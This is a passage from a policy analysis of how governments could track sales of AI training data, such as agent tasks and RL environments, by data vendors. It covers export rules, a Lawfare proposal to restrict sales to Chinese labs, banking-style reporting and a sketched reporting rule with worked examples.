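The nuclear model also faces a political objection. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argues that countries act together only after they agree on what a danger is and that it is credible. Countries had urgent reasons to strengthen nuclear controls, but in 2023 no one had established how AI might destroy the world.

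Researchers who favour verification reply by borrowing particular practices rather than the whole nuclear system. Scher points to the inspectors American regulators have stationed at every nuclear power plant since 1978. He also cites the short-notice inspections that countries can demand under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although none has yet done so. He accepts that secret AI research would be harder to find than past weapons programmes, because only chips and data centres have a notable physical presence. Baker and colleagues combine checks on chips with older methods such as interviews and intelligence work.

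Horowitz and Kahn's objection is even stronger for training data than for chips. Because so many tasks are available for free, refusing to sell a developer more would probably not stop it from training an agent.

The objection matters less if monitoring aims only to gather evidence. An export cartel fails if buyers can get the goods elsewhere, but an investigator can still learn from buyers who use a vendor anyway. Some might do so to save time or get better tasks, just as Libya kept buying from Khan after deciding that his first designs weren't worth what it had paid.

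## What would customer checks and end-use reports for data vendors require?

No country appears to require data vendors to find out whose model will train on their tasks, or to report the sale. The United States has rules for related goods, such as chips and personal data, and lawmakers could extend those rules or write a separate rule for data vendors. A reporting rule would easily catch a large order placed openly. It would catch an order split among small vendors only if it covered fairly small sales and enough of the vendors could identify the real buyer.

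### What the law covers in December 2026

The closest existing duties apply to developers. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required generative AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, including the datasets' sources and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The EU's AI Act requires a similar summary from makers of general-purpose models. Both laws apply to released models, so a developer that secretly trained an agent and kept it for its own use would not have to publish a summary.

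American export rules probably already cover a few sales by data vendors. Just Security explains that one set controls dual-use technology and another restricts defence-related technical data. A task about missile guidance might need a licence, but ordinary office and coding tasks generally don't.

The likely exception is a sale to a company on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. The developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, is on the list, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Zhipu's entry covers everything subject to the export rules, which normally includes unlisted software, so a vendor that sent Zhipu a copy of a training environment would probably need a licence. The vendor might not need one if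 it kept the environment on its own servers and let Zhipu connect to it, because the department has generally not treated remote use of software as an export.

The Justice Department's data security rule, in force since April 2025, bars or restricts deals that would give China and a few other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive personal data, such as health records or location histories. It would cover a set of agent tasks only if the set contained such data.

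In November 2026, the Commerce Department required companies to check their customers more closely, but only for computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the data centres must also identify their end users. The department's summary of the rule doesn't mention training data.

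The department can also act against a single company without writing a general rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a 12 June letter ordering Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. The department could conceivably send a similar letter to a data vendor, but there is no public sign that it has.

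The joint House report finds that American firms are helping supply the data that trains Chinese models. But the committees sent their document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, which they were examining as users of Chinese models. None of the report's five recommendation headings mentions data vendors, though one, on setting durable rules, is broad enough to include them.

The federal rules on exports and personal data concern access by foreign countries or people. They don't require vendors to tell the government what OpenAI or Google bought, so they wouldn't help enforce a domestic ban on training agents.

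### Dagher's case for stopping sales to Chinese labs

In *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Lawfare, September 2026), Ibrahim Dagher, a law and doctoral student at Yale, argues that the government could stop sales to Chinese labs without a new act of Congress. He reasons that a model needs both chips and training data, and that American policymakers have restricted chips but ignored data.

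Dagher's legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate transactions with foreigners during a declared national emergency. The Justice Department's data rule is already based on it. Dagher wants the department to add a rule that would prohibit or restrict "covered AI development services". Officials would update a list of the kinds of data it covers, from experts' written-out reasoning to RL environments, and a list of the developers that vendors couldn't freely supply.

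The act doesn't let the president directly restrict "informational materials", such as books and films. Dagher would avoid this limit by regulating the service of making data to a customer's specification. Open-source environments and datasets available to the general public would stay exempt.

That distinction doesn't cover the ready-made datasets that vendors sell privately. These aren't available to the general public, but no single customer specified them. A rule limited to custom work might lead Chinese labs to buy ready-made datasets instead.

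Dagher argues that data vendors can check their customers more easily than an AI company with millions of users can, because vendors serve only a handful of well-known customers. This is his reply to the expected objection that data is hard to control. His description fits the market today, but it would fit less well if ordinary companies became the vendors' main customers, as Mercor forecasts for itself. Having few customers also helps little if one of them is an intermediary.

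He also points to an existing reward scheme that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties for breaking rules under the emergency powers act. This could matter a lot in an industry with so many contractors. The scheme pays only if penalties exceed $1 million, and the maximum civil penalty is usually twice the value of the transaction. A contractor who reported an illegal $5 million order could therefore earn $1 million to $3 million if the maximum penalty were imposed, but a $300,000 order would be too small to qualify on its own.

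### Stopping sales and recording them are different aims

Dagher accepts that no rule will fully contain the flow of data to China, and wants to raise Beijing's costs. But a ban could make it harder for someone trying to detect undeclared agent training to learn who is buying what.

Scale AI reportedly gave up a deal with ByteDance in 2024 on national-security grounds, though no law required it to. Scale also had Pentagon contracts to protect. ByteDance kept buying from other vendors, apparently including Turing.

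Scale's refusal suggests that a vendor can establish who its customer is if it wants to. But Scale presumably now knows less about ByteDance's plans than it would have learned as a supplier. Under a ban, every American vendor that obeyed would lose the same kind of information. Tencent's staff, for instance, would have little reason to bring a shopping list to a conference if the American salespeople there couldn't sell to them.

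A licensing system could combine the two aims because each application would record a proposed purchase, but buyers who expected a refusal wouldn't apply. Another option is to let sales go ahead if the seller reports them. The November chip rule does this for American-headquartered companies in five countries where officials see a high risk of diversion. These companies can receive chips without a licence if the exporter files reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

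China may also restrict the trade. Dagher notes reports that Beijing is considering limits on transfers of training data. If both governments closed the market, neither would learn much from monitoring it.

### What cloud companies and banks have had to do

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The rule would have required the companies, and foreign resellers of their services, to collect each customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, and to identify its ultimate owners. If a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the cloud company would have had to tell the department within 15 days.

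The department doesn't appear to have issued a final version. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025. The November 2026 chip rule revives part of the idea by making overseas data centres identify their users, but it relies on export controls and starts from the customer's nationality. The 2024 proposal's treatment of resellers would be especially useful for training data, because without it the main vendor could truthfully name an intermediary as its customer without identifying the final buyer.

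Banks have checked customers and reported transactions for decades. American banks automatically report cash transactions above $10,000 and file a separate report when they suspect a crime. A customer who splits a deposit to avoid the $10,000 report commits an offence, even if the money was legally obtained. In the 2023 fiscal year, financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million cash transaction reports.

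Banks see no follow-up to most of their alerts about suspicious activity. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 institutions about their work in 2017. The institutions reviewed about 16 million computer-generated alerts and filed 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. At the institutions that tracked responses, a median of 4% of reports prompted a question from law enforcement. If that share held across all 19 institutions, about one alert in 625 led to a question.

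That overstates the number of false alarms, since investigators can search the reports years later without contacting the bank. The trade group also wants lighter rules. But the survey is still a good warning about asking private companies to judge what is suspicious. A bank can get into serious trouble for missing a crime and rarely suffers for reporting an innocent customer, so it reports many innocent customers.

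Data vendors would file far fewer reports. If they sold $4 billion of agent material a year under contracts averaging $400,000 a quarter, they would file 10,000 reports a year, or about 40 each working day, few enough for a small office to read them all.

### A reporting rule in enough detail to test

No legislature has proposed the following rule. It borrows from the cloud, banking and export rules, and its thresholds are illustrative.

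Any company that sells or resells environments, agent tasks, graders or trajectories would report its sales, as would staffing platforms that supply people to write them. Developers would report their purchases, including those from foreign vendors. Officials could then compare the two sets of reports, much as tax authorities compare the wages employers report with the income workers report.

A vendor would report once a client had ordered 100 tasks or $50,000 of material in a quarter. The office receiving the reports would add up each end client's purchases from all vendors and look more closely at any client whose total passed 1,000 tasks in twelve months. Surge noticeably improved an agent by training it on 1,000 tasks, so this threshold would miss some useful training, but a lower one would flag more benchmarks.

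**What the report contains.** It would have these fields:

| Field | What the vendor states | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| End client | The developer whose model will use the material, and any intermediary | The vendor may know only the intermediary |
| Task type | Occupations, programs used, typical length and kind of grader | Broad categories hide a lot, and narrow ones reveal trade secrets |
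| Volume | Number of tasks, copies of software and price | One environment may hold one task or hundreds |
| Exclusivity | Whether anyone else may buy the material | Says little about the buyer's purpose |
| Resale | Whether the buyer may pass it on, and to whom it has done so | Files can move without a sale |
| Intended use | Training, testing or both, as the buyer declares it | The use can change after delivery |
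| Link to a model | Whether the vendor adjusted the tasks to an unreleased model | Doesn't apply to ready-made sets |

The last field covers the clearest sign of training that a specification can contain. A vendor can fill it in from its own records, without judging whether the customer is suspicious.

Vendors would report custom work within ten days of signing the contract and ready-made material before delivery. Nobody would have to wait for approval, so the rule would avoid the delays of Iran's procurement channel.

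The Commerce Department could receive the reports, since it has experience with export licences. So could the regulator in the Sanders and Casar bill, if Congress created it. Either would need someone to check that it acted on them. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* relays reports that the department paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying American computing to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted officials. The department put the company on the Entity List only in late November 2026, after the affair became public. An inspector general with access to the vendors' reports could at least notice such a delay.

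To protect confidential information, vendors would keep the tasks and contracts for perhaps five years and hand them over only if officials opened an inquiry. The law would exempt the reports from freedom of information requests and punish officials who leaked them. Foreign inspectors under a treaty might see only each developer's total.

A rule like this would need new legislation. The emergency powers act and export controls don't cover a sale between two American companies. In 2023, the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers report large training runs. An agency might try to use the same law here, but Congress has to renew it periodically, and the next president could drop the requirement, as Trump did with Biden's.

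### A large order and a split one

Suppose a developer orders 5,000 office tasks from one large vendor for $5 million and gives its real name. The vendor reports the order within ten days. The office sees that the developer has ordered more than 1,000 tasks and looks it up in the register of declared agent training. If the developer is listed, officials have nothing more to do.

If a developer buys tasks without declaring any agent training, officials would ask what the tasks are for. A developer that said it was testing would have to explain why it needed ten times as many tasks as APEX-Agents, Mercor's benchmark, contains. Officials could then read the contract to see whether the vendor had adjusted the tasks to an unreleased model.

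They would also have time, because the report would arrive before most of the tasks existed. At 13 hours a task, 200 experts working full-time would need about eight weeks to finish the order. A developer trying to hide its training would be unlikely to buy this way, so the rule would mainly help here by clearing honest buyers quickly.

Suppose the developer wants 2,000 tasks, about the number that substantially improved Alibaba's Qwen model, and buys 250 from each of eight small vendors. At $1,000 a task, each contract is worth $250,000. The office would receive eight reports under the lower threshold, but none under a rule that covered only contracts above $1 million.

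Eight reports are useful only if officials can connect them. They need at least four that name the real developer to reach 1,000 tasks. If each vendor has the same chance of identifying it, independently of the others, the results are:

| Chance that each vendor names the real developer | Chance that officials connect at least 1,000 tasks to it |
|---|---|
| 80% | 99% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 20% | 6% |

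If each vendor's chance of spotting a disguised customer is independent of the others', even mediocre customer checks would work fairly well, but poor ones would be almost useless. That assumption is optimistic, because a disguise that fools one vendor may well fool the others.

If the eight vendors all sold to the same intermediary, officials would still see 2,000 tasks going to a company that had declared no training, and could ask it who its client was. If the developer used several intermediaries, officials would have to find an owner, bank account or delivery address that the orders shared. Nuclear analysts look for the same kind of link between orders. Officials might also detect the purchases by checking the developer's own purchase list, which would have to omit them, against its accounts.

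Splitting an order between vendors wouldn't be suspicious in itself, because leading developers already use many vendors. The law could make it an offence to split an order to avoid a report, as in banking, but prosecutors would have to prove the motive.

### Objections

Of the objections, the cost to small firms is the easiest to estimate. A start-up with three customers would file 12 reports a year. At five hours each and $100 an hour, that is $6,000, or less than 0.2% of revenue if each customer paid $300,000 a quarter. Checking who owns each new client would add to this, and a founder with ten employees might still resent the burden. But the 19 institutions in the banking survey spent about $2.4 billion on compliance in 2017 largely because they had to monitor millions of transactions, while most data vendors have few enough customers to know them all by name.

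Trade secrets are a more serious problem. A rival that learned a developer had bought 5,000 accounting tasks in March would know what the developer's next product might do, even without seeing the tasks. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing in part that the law would expose its trade secrets. Confidential reports to an official are much less damaging than the public summaries that law requires, but they can leak. In 2020, BuzzFeed News and other outlets published stories based on more than 2,100 secret suspicious activity reports that a Treasury employee had leaked. Developers would have to weigh that risk against the one they already take with vendors, which the breach at Mercor and Scale's publicly accessible documents showed.

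The free speech objection is stronger against a ban than against a reporting requirement. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated the sale of information as speech and struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of pharmacies' prescription records for marketing. Dagher's focus on services is meant to avoid such a challenge, but a court might decide that a custom dataset is still information. A confidential reporting requirement would still let the seller sell, and courts have generally been more tolerant of rules that make companies disclose facts about their business, though they do strike some down.

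Researchers could fairly object to a rule that made university groups register before sharing a benchmark. The rule could exempt anything released free to the public, as Dagher's would. This exemption would lose little, since a free download involves no sale to report. The rule would still cover paid academic work above the threshold, because a developer could otherwise avoid it by commissioning tasks through a university.

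Sales could also move to vendors abroad. A developer in the United States would still have to report what it bought from them, but officials would no longer get the seller's report. They would get no report from either side if a lab in Beijing bought from a vendor in Beijing.

How much business vendors would lose depends on how reporting affects their buyers. A lab that expects a vendor to file only a short confidential form may accept that in order to use Mercor's network of experts. A lab that expects the form to lead to a ban will probably look elsewhere. A government that wanted the records would therefore have to promise not to use them to stop lawful sales, and Chinese labs would have little reason to believe that promise.
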